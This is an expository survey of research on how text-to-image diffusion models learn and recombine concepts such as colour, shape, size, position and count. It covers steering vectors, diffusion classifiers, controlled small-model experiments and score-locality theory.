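A cleaner way to test whether a model can produce an image, however the prompt is worded, is to leave the weights unchanged and search for an input that produces it. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) did this with small diffusion models trained on pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The pictures used three shapes and three colours, and the two shapes in a picture always had different colours, which gives 54 combinations.

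To reach a target combination, they collected pictures of it and searched for a vector v that minimised the average of

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c + v)‖²

over those pictures. This is the ordinary training objective, except that only v changes. They then added v to the text vectors c while the model generated new pictures. In another version, they added a vector to the middle layer of the U-Net instead.

With balanced training data, prompts and vectors added to the text both succeeded more than 90% of the time. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made a concept rarer, the success rate fell slowly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the training pictures, then dropped sharply. In one experiment they removed every picture with a square in front but kept squares behind other shapes. Prompts for a square in front then failed, but adding a vector to the text worked more than half the time, which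 shows that the model could still draw the combination.

Leaving information out of the captions did more damage. If the captions never mentioned the colour of the back shape, for example, the model produced that colour almost at random, even when a prompt specified it. Added vectors helped, but when the captions described fewer than two of the four properties, average success stayed below 30%. The training pictures still contained all the colours and shapes, so including a concept in the pictures was not enough to make it easy to elicit.

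Like the drawn dials, the added vector may carry information that the model lacked, because it comes from pictures of the target. Still, it has to work through the frozen weights, so a success shows that those weights can produce the picture, but not that the model had already combined "square" and "in front" by itself.

Larger generators have hidden abilities of this kind too. According to *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023), Stable Diffusion failed on concepts with fewer than 10,000 training pictures, such as a pay phone, but could draw them without retraining when it started from carefully chosen noise. *ADAPT* (2026) describes another method that needs no retraining. GPT-4o supplies a more common prompt related to the rare one, and the generator uses it while making the image.

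*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 tends to draw objects that a prompt mentions but does not ask for, for example in a figure of speech. The generator could leave the object out when the prompt added that it should not appear, so the original error came from how the system interpreted the mention.

### How much can priors explain?

Image generators have an unusually strong default for clocks, so clocks may not be typical. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, built a broader test from 1,092 scenarios based on school subjects such as physics and biology. Each scenario has three prompts. One follows the real world, one changes a law of nature and describes how the result looks, and one changes the law without describing the result, so the model has to infer it.

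With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, FLUX.2 dev scored 0.83, 0.48 and 0.29 on the three kinds of prompt, and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67. The relevant drop is from the first score to the second, because the second kind of prompt describes what to draw and requires little reasoning. This drop comes partly from the scoring method, which sets the later scores to zero whenever a model fails the ordinary version of the scenario.

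A smaller test used 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together. Ten open models scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on these pairs, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on common pairs. Rarity matters, but the models still got most of the rare pairs right.

Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of objects and attributes with descriptions. If a name triggers a stereotyped picture, avoiding the name should help. All ten models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09, and the descriptions may have helped just because they were more explicit. Stereotypes tied to particular names therefore seem to explain a small part of these failures.

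### What goes missing from thousands of pictures

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) searched for missing concepts systematically instead of relying on failures that someone had noticed. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a large collection gathered from the web, and had four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw new pictures from the same captions.

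They ran the real and generated pictures through DINOv2, a separate vision network, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activity into 32,000 features. Some of these correspond to recognisable things, such as bird feeders. For each feature k they computed

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means no difference. They called a feature suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9, which correspond to differences in average activation of about 2.2 either way.

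Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. All four generators had a longer tail of suppressed features than of exaggerated ones, and rare features tended to deviate more. The values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for version 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. According to the paper, all four learned from LAION-5B, so the training data cannot be the only cause of the deviations.

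A suppressed feature doesn't show that the concept is missing. Web captions often leave out visible things, and nothing prompts a generator to draw a bird feeder if the caption doesn't mention one. Even when the caption mentions it, a low average shows only that the generator draws it too seldom, which any of the three causes could produce. The features also describe DINOv2's activity, not the generator's. The method is useful for finding candidates for missing concepts, which researchers would then have to test with direct prompts, reference pictures or added vectors.

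Two generators can also differ without either being wrong. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues introduce CompCon, a method for finding such differences. A vision-language model compares pictures that two generators made from the same prompts and lists things that appear more often in one set, such as flames. A language model then proposes what kind of prompt triggers the difference and writes new prompts of that kind. Pictures made from these prompts are used to test the proposal, which the language model revises over several rounds.

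To test CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues made 60 sets of pictures with known differences by secretly adding a phrase, such as "neon colors", to half the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, CompCon's best guess scored 0.60 for naming the visual difference and 0.64 for describing the prompts that triggered it. An earlier method, VisDiff, scored 0.47 for naming the visual difference.

On real generators, CompCon found that PixArt often adds flames to images when the prompt describes strong emotion, such as an enraged opera singer's, while SDXL-Lightning does not. PixArt also tends to draw wet streets for bleak city scenes. The prompts don't mention flames or wet streets, so each generator uses its own defaults, and we can't tell from the missing flames whether SDXL-Lightning can draw them.

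Another difference does look like a failure. When a prompt combined something cared for with something neglected, such as a blooming garden around an abandoned gas station, SDXL-Lightning tended to leave out the decay. The model may lack a good concept of decay, or the blooming garden may have outweighed the decay in the prompt. Asking for the abandoned gas station alone would help distinguish these explanations.

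### Can a model recognise what it cannot draw?

If a model could pick the right caption for a picture it never manages to draw, that would be evidence that it distinguishes the concepts involved. Researchers can use a denoiser to choose between captions without extra training, a method called a diffusion classifier. They add noise to an existing picture, have the denoiser estimate the noise once with each candidate caption, and choose the caption with the smallest average error over many noise samples and noise levels. This is the same error that the denoiser was trained to minimise.

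*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) applied the method to Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in different orders. A model gets credit only if it matches both pictures correctly, so a strict bag-of-words model would get none. Stable Diffusion did significantly better than OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, although the two shared a text encoder. The improvement must therefore come from how the denoiser uses the text.

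The advantage is less general than this suggests. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten benchmarks. The newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, beat the CLIP models on spatial positions, but CLIP models usually did better on objects and counting. The newest version averaged 39%, compared with 43% for its predecessors, even though it draws combinations far better.

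To compare drawing with recognition, Jeong and colleagues had each version draw the GenEval prompts, and three people picked out the correct pictures. For prompts about position, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 6 correct pictures out of 400 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced 113. Each version then tried to recognise its own correct pictures. Drawing and recognition had a correlation of 0.77. But this test can't show whether a model recognises things it can't draw, because it uses only pictures that the model drew correctly.

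A different problem is that models can be less accurate on pictures from other sources. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium lost as much as 40% of its accuracy on some tasks when the pictures came from an older version. Much of this loss seems to depend on the noise level. With little noise the caption hardly affects the estimate, and with too much the original picture is lost, so only the levels in between are informative. After Jeong and colleagues used a small part of the data to learn which levels to weight, the model's accuracy on a test of binding rose from 63% to 98%. A low recognition score, like a bad picture, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is missing.

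In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing that a model can recognise colour combinations it usually fails to draw. They gave Stable Diffusion 2 pictures of two fruits or vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a purple banana, and had it choose the colour of one of them. It chose correctly 62% of the time and picked the other object's colour 34% of the time. In Jeong and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew two objects in the requested colours in only 36 of 400 pictures. However, choosing from a short list is much easier than drawing, since a guess will sometimes be right.

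With natural colours, the same classifier did much worse, choosing the correct colour 21% of the time and the other object's colour 64% of the time. Given a picture of a strawberry and a banana, for example, it would usually prefer "a yellow strawberry and another object" to "a red strawberry and another object". The model very probably has the concept of a red strawberry. Fathi and colleagues explain that the word "strawberry" already accounts for the red, so adding "yellow" reduces the error on the banana. They also found that diffusion classifiers rely more than OpenCLIP does on large objects and backgrounds, so some correct choices may come from the wrong cues.

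There is also a reason to expect models to be better at recognizing pictures than at drawing them. A classifier works from a noisy version of a finished picture, in which the layout is often still visible, while a generator starts from pure noise and has to produce the layout in its early steps. If those steps produce a default layout, the denoiser may draw the wrong picture even though it would respond correctly to the right one.

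Models that produce both text and pictures sometimes get something right in one form and wrong in the other. *GIR-Bench* (2025) found that such models often work out the right answer in text but fail to carry it over into the picture. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes the reverse in a model that could reproduce familiar artworks but made more than seven times as many factual errors when it described them in words. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that models answered a large share of questions correctly in only one of the two forms. A model that fails in one form may therefore still have the knowledge and express it in the other.

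## Does a generator learn parts it can recombine?

When a commercial generator draws a purple banana, outsiders can't tell whether it learned from pictures of purple bananas, because they don't know its training data. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* that the usual benchmarks have the same problem, because their scores can't separate generalization from retrieval of familiar patterns.

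Even when a generator's training data is public, it is hard to tell which combinations are missing from it. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) searched the captions of LAION-2B, a public collection of pictures from the web, and found "in front of" more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". But web captions often leave out visible things, so searching them can't establish that a combination is absent from the pictures. Researchers therefore train small generators from scratch on pictures they make themselves, leaving out chosen combinations.

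### Learning in order of distance

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used pictures of a single object that is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. This gives eight classes. They arranged the classes in a "concept graph", in which a line joins any two classes that differ in exactly one property. With three two-valued properties, the graph is a cube. The distance between two classes is the number of properties in which they differ, so a large red circle is at distance 2 from a small blue circle.

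They trained a U-Net on four of the classes: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. (The paper's list of the four contains an error, but this set fits its experiments.) The model therefore saw every shape, colour and size. Three of the four held-out classes, including large blue triangles, are at distance 1 from the nearest training class, and the fourth, small blue triangles, is at distance 2. The model received one number for each property instead of a sentence, so a poor text encoder couldn't have caused the failures.

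The model learned the training classes first, then the classes at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the training data, but the objects stayed mostly red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass the model began to draw the distance-1 classes in blue, and around the fortieth it drew small blue triangles. When Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth property, which extended the distances to 3, the model again learned the classes in order of distance.

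So a denoiser can learn to draw a combination that was certainly absent from its training data. The result also depends on when one tests the model, which would have seemed unable to do this after 30 passes.

### Why the last combination arrives suddenly

A picture of a small blue triangle is correct only if its size, colour and shape are all correct. Okawa and colleagues used one classifier each for shape, colour and size to estimate the probability that a picture had the requested property, then multiplied the three probabilities to get a joint score. If each probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, the joint score rises almost sixfold, from 0.125 to 0.729. They call this disproportionate rise multiplicative emergence.

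The average of the three scores would rise only from 0.5 to 0.9, so part of the suddenness comes from multiplying them. The product is still the better measure here, because a small red triangle should not get two-thirds credit when the request was for a small blue one. In the actual experiment, colour delayed success on the combination, since the model mostly got shape and size right well before it could make the triangle blue.

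Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for the delay. Suppose that a combination needs n abilities, and that the model has a probability p of acquiring each one at any given step, independently of the others. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, a model has a 90% chance of having learned a single ability after 45 steps. Reaching the same chance of having learned all three of three abilities takes 66 steps, and all ten of ten takes 89. The waiting time grows much more slowly than the number of abilities, so a model that keeps training should gain many combinations within a short period.

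The formula assumes that the abilities are independent, but the training data can make them dependent. In another experiment by Okawa and colleagues, the only small objects in the training pictures were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. It had seen both small objects and circles, but nothing in the data separated "small" from "triangle". Further training on large blue triangles did not correct the error, and training on the missing small circles made the model lose shapes and colours it had already learned.

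Rarity alone doesn't explain why blue came last in the main experiment. Blue objects appeared in only one of the four training classes, but so did triangles and small objects. A year later, some of the same researchers found a likelier explanation (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*). They varied the difference between the two colours and between the two sizes, and found that the model learned a property faster when changing it altered the pixels more. They call the size of this pixel change the concept signal.

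### Combinations that prompts do not bring out

Park and colleagues trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue ones. Early in training, the models drew large blue circles if colour had the stronger signal, and small red ones if size did. Later the outputs shifted, sometimes abruptly, towards small blue circles.

To see what changed at the turn, Park and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training and tested each copy in three ways. They used the ordinary prompt, added a vector for "blue" to the model's internal activity, and exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With the ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. With either intervention, all five runs succeeded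 from about 6,000 steps.

The same pushes towards blue failed before the turn, so their strength alone can't explain why they worked later. By step 6,000, the weights had changed in a way that made small blue circles possible, although the ordinary prompt did not yet produce them. Park and colleagues call this a hidden capability.

They then copied the part of the network that processes the input from the end of training into the earlier copies. In runs where the ordinary prompt eventually worked, this made it work in copies from about the same point as the interventions did. What the earlier copies lacked was therefore mainly a good link from the input to the rest of the network. (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a related effect in language models, in which copying attention patterns into an earlier version of a model brings out an ability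 early.)

The parallel is loose. In the 2026 study of language models, the copying supplied the missing part, but exaggerating the colour in the input does not change the network.

Incomplete captions can also hide a capability. In a version with shapes, Park and colleagues trained a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but deleted the word "red" from some of the prompts for red triangles. The more often they deleted it, the more the model associated "triangle" with red, and when asked for blue triangles it drew purple ones and then red ones. With the word missing from half of those prompts, ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps, while exaggerated prompts worked in all five after about 1,000.

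The effect also appeared in photographs of faces. Even after two million training steps, one model could not generate women with hats from a prompt, but intervening on its internal activity produced them from about 500,000 steps onward.

### Swing-by dynamics

In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) used a problem simple enough to solve on paper to explain why a model would move towards a familiar class on its way to a new combination. They reasoned that a good generator given "small, blue" returns a picture that a classifier reads as "small, blue", so the concepts in its output match those in its input. They therefore left out the pictures and trained small networks to copy a list of numbers, one per concept.

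In the training data, each cluster of examples has a large value for one concept and values near zero for the others. The test example has large values for all of them. In a network with one layer and small initial weights, the output for concept k after training time t is approximately

(1 − e^(−aₖt)) · μₖ, where aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

Here μₖ is the strength of the concept's signal, σₖ is the spread of its values in the data, and s is the number of clusters. Stronger and more varied concepts are faster to learn. With two clusters, signals of 1 and 2, and a spread of 0.05, the weaker concept takes about four times as long to reach 90% of its target.

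This network learns each concept separately and moves steadily towards the right answer. A network with two layers can take a detour. Suppose that its two concepts are colour and size, with colour the stronger. Its output for size is

size output = w₁ · size input + w₂ · colour input

The correct weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and both start near zero. If w₂ starts slightly above zero, it grows at first, so that "blue" in the input pushes the output towards "small". This is an error for the large blue circles in the training data, but it happens to help with the small blue circle in the test, which makes the network seem to generalize.

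Training then strengthens the direct link for colour and drives w₂ back to zero as that link grows. The output swings towards the large blue circle. It turns again and reaches the small blue circle only when w₁ grows. The error on the new combination therefore falls, rises and falls again. If training suppresses a direct link too strongly before that link can grow, the network never learns the combination.

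Yang and colleagues found the same bend and rise in error in a diffusion model that drew coloured circles. Their proofs cover only a linear network with small initial weights and clearly different signal strengths, so the diffusion result supports their overall account more than each step of it. The result is still a reason to distrust early success on an unseen combination, because that success may come from a link that training will later remove.

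### Scenes with several objects

Each of these pictures contained a single object. Jeong and colleagues built MOSAIC, a set of computer-generated scenes with several objects, to test three kinds of combination. In the attribute task, a sphere and a cube each have one of ten colours. In the relation task, a sphere in one of ten colours lies in one of ten directions from a brown sphere. In the counting task, a scene contains one to ten spheres, all in one of ten colours.

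Each task has 100 possible pairs, which form a ten-by-ten grid. Jeong and colleagues removed one, three, five or eight diagonals from the training data. A diagonal contains each row and each column once, so every colour, direction and number stayed in the data. With eight diagonals removed, each value still appeared with two partners. The team trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers of about 90 million parameters on 10,000 to 100,000 pictures, and kept the number of pictures nearly constant as they removed pairs.

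Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as the number of missing pairs grew. It fell most for relations, less for counting and least for attributes. With half of the pairs missing, the models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and their counting errors were usually off by one. Their errors in direction were scattered around the circle with no clear pattern.

Relations were easy to learn but hard to recombine. On pairs from the training data, the models did well on both attributes and relations, and had more trouble with counting. In a simpler counting test without the colours, models trained on 2,000 pictures memorised them and reached almost perfect accuracy, but those trained on 10,000 did much worse. One model trained on 10,000 pictures always drew a single sphere correctly, but drew ten correctly only 44% of the time. As training continued, it drew too few spheres increasingly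 often, although its training error kept falling. With 100,000 pictures, the problem largely disappeared.

Much of the difficulty with counting comes from the many positions objects can take. In a more realistic version with cars, a model trained on 10,000 pictures drew the right number 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the cars in the training pictures were placed in fixed regions. Fixed regions helped much less with pairs of number and colour that were missing from the training pictures, because counting improved but colour accuracy fell.

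Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the input was the problem. They replaced the encoder with one they had trained separately to keep different values apart, but this barely helped a U-Net. CLIP's text encoder helped a diffusion transformer more, but accuracy still fell as they removed more pairs. Longer training made no difference.

They conclude that the failures reflect a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, since larger training sets improved accuracy on the missing pairs. The ranking may also depend on how they defined the tasks. Each direction was a sector only 18° wide, which is much stricter than "left of". It would be useful to test whether relations still rank last with four broad directions.

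The gap remained with more varied objects. Jeong and colleagues trained models on pairs of objects from ten categories, including bicycles, dogs and laptops, then requested pairs that were not in the training data. The models often drew only one of the two objects.

### Skills inside and beyond the training range

Sethi and colleagues returned to plain shapes but tested more properties. In their Visual Generative Lab, they train a diffusion transformer of about 22 million parameters on 64 × 64 pixel images and check the results with simple measuring programs. In the first experiments, each model learned one skill from a limited range of values.

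| Skill | Range in training | Tested outside the range | Accuracy, training values | Accuracy, values in between | Accuracy, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (radius) | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | at least 4 pixels further out | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | the remaining angles | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
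| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 objects | 100% | none | 52.5% |

The models did well on values between those they were trained on, but not on values far outside that range. For size, they succeeded up to about 4 pixels above it. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference to any of the four skills.

The results for rotation varied widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on the same data, changing only the random seed. All ten were equally accurate inside the training range. Outside it, four stayed within 2° of the requested angle on average, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three by more than 40°. Perfect results on familiar values therefore don't show whether a network has learned a rule that extends to new ones.

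Next they tested combinations of shape and colour. Every model trained on about 15,000 pictures, so models trained on more combinations had fewer pictures of each. The table gives each model's accuracy on the combinations left out of its training.

| Shapes × colours | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 38% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 × 16 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
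| 8 × 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With four shapes and eight colours, the first model saw 8 combinations about 1,875 times each, and the last, which did far better, saw 24 combinations about 625 times each. When Sethi and colleagues added more pictures of the same combinations, accuracy did not rise consistently. Extra pictures of a red circle repeat a pairing the model has already learned, while a green circle adds evidence that colour and shape vary separately.

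The number of colours that each shape appears with seems to matter most. Accuracy was near 40% when a shape appeared with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. This fits the results from MOSAIC, where accuracy was lowest when each value had only two partners.

This result seems to conflict with the first experiment on the cube, in which blue appeared only on large circles and the model still learned to draw small blue triangles. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because properties such as colour and size varied continuously in the earlier experiments, so the models were trained on many intermediate cases, while MOSAIC has ten separate values for each property.

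Most other pairs of skills also improved with variety. For position and size, accuracy on size in unseen combinations rose from 46% to almost 100% as the share of combinations in training rose from 25% to 75%. These experiments isolate the effect of variety less well, because the number of pictures grew along with the number of combinations. Shape and count did not improve, largely because the models drew touching objects that merged into one.

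### Recombination without separate parts

If a model stored its skills separately, requesting an unfamiliar value of one attribute shouldn't affect its accuracy on the others. Sethi and colleagues tested this with a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour. When they requested an unfamiliar size, accuracy on the other three attributes stayed at 100%. When they requested an unfamiliar position, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32% and size accuracy fell to 80%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Both requests were within the training range. The model recombined all four skills perfectly within that range, so good recombination doesn't prove that the parts are independent.

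An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) trained small models to draw a blurred spot at a requested horizontal and vertical position. With 32 positions on each axis, a model that learns the axes separately could need only about 64 examples, while one that learns every location separately would need 1,024. The researchers made the training data ten times finer horizontally than vertically, which should have made a model with separate axes more accurate horizontally. Instead, accuracy was generally higher vertically, and the quality of the internal representations of the two axes rose and fell together. The researchers take this as a sign, though not proof, that the model had not fully separated the axes.

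### From small models to large ones

The small models drew combinations that were certainly missing from their training data, which shows that ordinary denoising training can produce compositional generalization. The experiments also add to the evidence that a model can have a capability even when a prompt fails to elicit it.

The numbers don't transfer in the same way. Six colours per shape was enough for a 22-million-parameter model that drew one plain object on a pale background. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for foxes and lipstick. Okawa and colleagues compare such models to laboratory animals, since studying them can suggest mechanisms to look for in people but doesn't settle how to treat patients. Park and colleagues add that real concepts often form hierarchies or describe relations, unlike the colour and size of a circle.

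Most of the small models also received numbers or labels instead of sentences, which can make a task easier. When Sethi and colleagues described each size in a sentence and encoded the sentence with CLIP, accuracy on sizes between the training values fell from 97% to 13%. They ran this test only once, but it suggests that results from models without text may overestimate how well generators that take text prompts perform.

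Some findings do reappear at a larger scale. Jeong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on two tasks, spatial relations and counting, using 1,500 captioned pictures for each. Its accuracy on spatial relations improved, but its counting got worse even as the training error fell, much as in the small models.

Sethi and colleagues also gave eight existing generators simple prompts about red circles and arrows. The best of them, FLUX.2 klein, put the circle in the right one of nine places 89% of the time, pointed the arrow in the right one of eight directions 74% of the time, and drew the right number of circles 58% of the time. None of the eight followed a requested size better than chance. The small models learned size easily when the training data specified it, so a denoiser's design doesn't prevent it from learning size. The eight generators may have failed because their training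 captions rarely state how much of the frame an object fills, but checking this would require those captions.

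## Why can a model draw a combination it never saw?

Small generators drew blue triangles and other combinations that their training data certainly lacked. Those experiments show how this ability depends on the data, but not what a network has to learn to acquire it. One explanation starts from the score, the quantity that a denoiser in effect estimates.

### The score of a picture with two halves

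Write p(z) for the probability density of a noisy picture z at a given noise level. The score is

s(z) = ∇ log p(z)

The score has one entry for each number in the picture, and each entry is the rate at which the log probability changes as that number increases. With Stable Diffusion 3's mixing rule, where t is the weight of the noise, the score equals −1/t times the average noise over all the clean pictures that could have produced z. So a denoiser that estimates the noise also estimates the score.

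Suppose that every picture has one object in its left half and one in its right half, and that the prompt gives a condition for each, such as "red cube" for the left (c_L) and "blue sphere" for the right (c_R). Suppose also that, once the conditions are fixed, the two halves are independent, so that the exact position of the cube carries no information about the sphere. Then

p(z | c_L, c_R) = p(z_L | c_L) · p(z_R | c_R)

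Adding noise preserves this, because each pixel gets its own independent noise. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p(z | c_L, c_R) = log p(z_L | c_L) + log p(z_R | c_R)

The score at a left-hand pixel is the derivative of this sum with respect to that pixel. The right-hand term doesn't contain the pixel, so its derivative is zero, and the score depends only on the left half of the noisy picture and on "red cube".

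For example, if each half is a single pixel and "light" means a brightness of 0.8, the noisy left pixel has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.25 at t = 0.5. If its current value is 0.6, its score is (0.4 − 0.6) / 0.25 = −0.8. This score doesn't depend on the right pixel's value or on how the prompt describes the right half.

With ten possible conditions on each side, there are 100 pairs but only 20 kinds of half-picture, and ten well-chosen pairs include all 20. If a network computes each half's score from that half alone, learning the right scores for those ten pairs also gives it the right scores for the other 90. But a network won't necessarily learn to do this. If it trains on only those ten pairs, the left-hand condition can be predicted from the right-hand one, so a network that relies on the wrong condition can do equally well until it is given a new pair. This may be partly why small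 models recombined colours and shapes better when each shape had appeared in many colours.

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, built nearly this case from pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network on some pairs and tested it on others in two ways. The ordinary way gives the network both digits at once. The alternative runs the same network with only the left digit, only the right digit and no digit, and combines the results as

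ε̂(∅) + w · [ε̂(L) + ε̂(R) − 2 · ε̂(∅)]

Over eight unseen pairs, with 300 pictures of each, scoring the two digits separately reduced the number of wrong pictures from 323 to 171. The weights therefore held usable information about each digit that the joint request did not fully use. Most of the benefit came early, since scoring the digits separately during just the first 15% of the denoising raised accuracy from 87.2% to 92.5%. In a model trained by flow matching, the family of methods that Stable Diffusion 3 uses, errors fell from 158 to 99, and the best time to separate the digits was slightly later.

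### Novelty from local patches

An earlier theory explains how diffusion models produce new pictures when there is no prompt. It starts from the fact that a perfect denoiser could only copy its training pictures. The exact score for a finite training set pulls a noisy picture towards the training pictures, weighting each by the probability that it is the original beneath the noise. As the noisy picture gets closer to one of them, the pull towards that one strengthens, until the result is a copy. A network can therefore produce new pictures only because it fails to learn the exact score.

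Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the estimate at a pixel depends only on a patch around it, and equivariance means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. They derived a formula for the best possible score under these limits, which can be calculated from the training pictures without training a network. For each pixel, the formula compares the surrounding patch with patches from the training set and pulls the pixel towards the centres of the closest matches. Distant parts of the picture can match different training pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

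The paper's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The exact score can produce only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, the local score can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it.

The formula also predicted each picture that trained networks would draw from the same starting noise. On four sets of small pictures, the median r² for the best-matching network was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Kamb and Ganguli fitted the patch size at each noise level to the networks. The formula also reproduced trousers with three legs. Late in denoising the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture. For a network with attention layers, r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score. That network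 often drew a coherent object where the formula gave a mosaic, and Kamb and Ganguli leave the role of attention open.

Locality isn't confined to convolutional networks, however. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues compared four networks, including two transformers, with the exact denoiser. All four differed from it in similar ways, mainly at intermediate noise levels. Niedoba and colleagues also built a denoiser from patches of training images, again without training a network. Its pictures had a similar layout to the networks' but contained visible flaws.

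These theories can explain how patches of a red cube and a blue sphere end up in the same picture, but their formulas don't include the prompt, so they can't explain why one prompt produces that picture and another doesn't. Locality between pixels also doesn't determine how the words act. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 3 that limits attention between image patches to a small window but leaves the text available everywhere. In such a network, "blue" could still affect the patches of the cube.

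### Locality in the conditions

We need to define a correct combination before we can bring in prompts. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, considered two models that each draw a single object, the first in the lower left corner and the second in the upper right. Multiplying the models' probabilities can't give a picture with both objects, because each model assigns such a picture a probability of zero. A common method based on Bayes' rule, which also divides by the picture's probability under all single-object scenes, has the same problem.

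Their definition, projective composition, instead requires the combined pictures to match each model in the aspect it is responsible for, such as the pixels near one corner. One way to achieve this is to start with the score for an empty scene and add, for each object, the difference between the score with that object and the score without it. This difference is zero away from the object, so each model adds its object without changing the rest of the scene. In their experiments, this worked for several objects but got worse as more were added, while the Bayes method often drew no objects at all.

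Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, applies the idea to a single model that receives several conditions. Let J be the set of active conditions, and let each condition j govern a region Mⱼ that overlaps no other. The model's distribution is a conditional projective composition if, for every choice of J,

p(x | c_J) = p(x_rest | ∅) · ∏ p(x_Mⱼ | cⱼ), with the product over all j in J

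where x_rest contains the pixels outside the active regions, and ∅ means no condition. This is the two-halves formula with more regions and a background.

A local conditional score is one whose entry at pixel i needs only a limited set of pixels, Nᵢ, and a limited set of conditions, Lᵢ:

sᵢ(x | c_J) = ∂ log p(x_Nᵢ | c_Lᵢ) / ∂xᵢ

The pixels in Nᵢ don't have to be neighbours. The essential point is that most pixels and conditions have no effect on the entry.

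Bradley proves that the two properties are equivalent when the sets match, so that a pixel in region Mⱼ depends only on the pixels in Mⱼ and on condition cⱼ. The argument about the two halves already gives one direction, from separate regions to a local score. For the other, take pixel i in one region and pixel k in another. If the score at i doesn't change with xₖ, then

∂² log p / ∂xᵢ∂xₖ = 0

This rules out any term that links the two pixels, such as xᵢ · xₖ, whose mixed derivative is 1. The log probability must therefore be a sum of separate functions, one per region, and each function can involve only its own condition. Exponentiating the sum gives the product again. (The proof also needs the regions to be independent when no condition is active, which the definition doesn't state. A plain, empty background satisfies this.)

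Real objects cast shadows and hide one another, so the image regions they occupy are never fully independent. Bradley also shows that weak dependence makes the local score only slightly wrong, and that the error shrinks as noise increases. A network could therefore use local scores to set the number and positions of objects at high noise, then handle shadows at lower noise.

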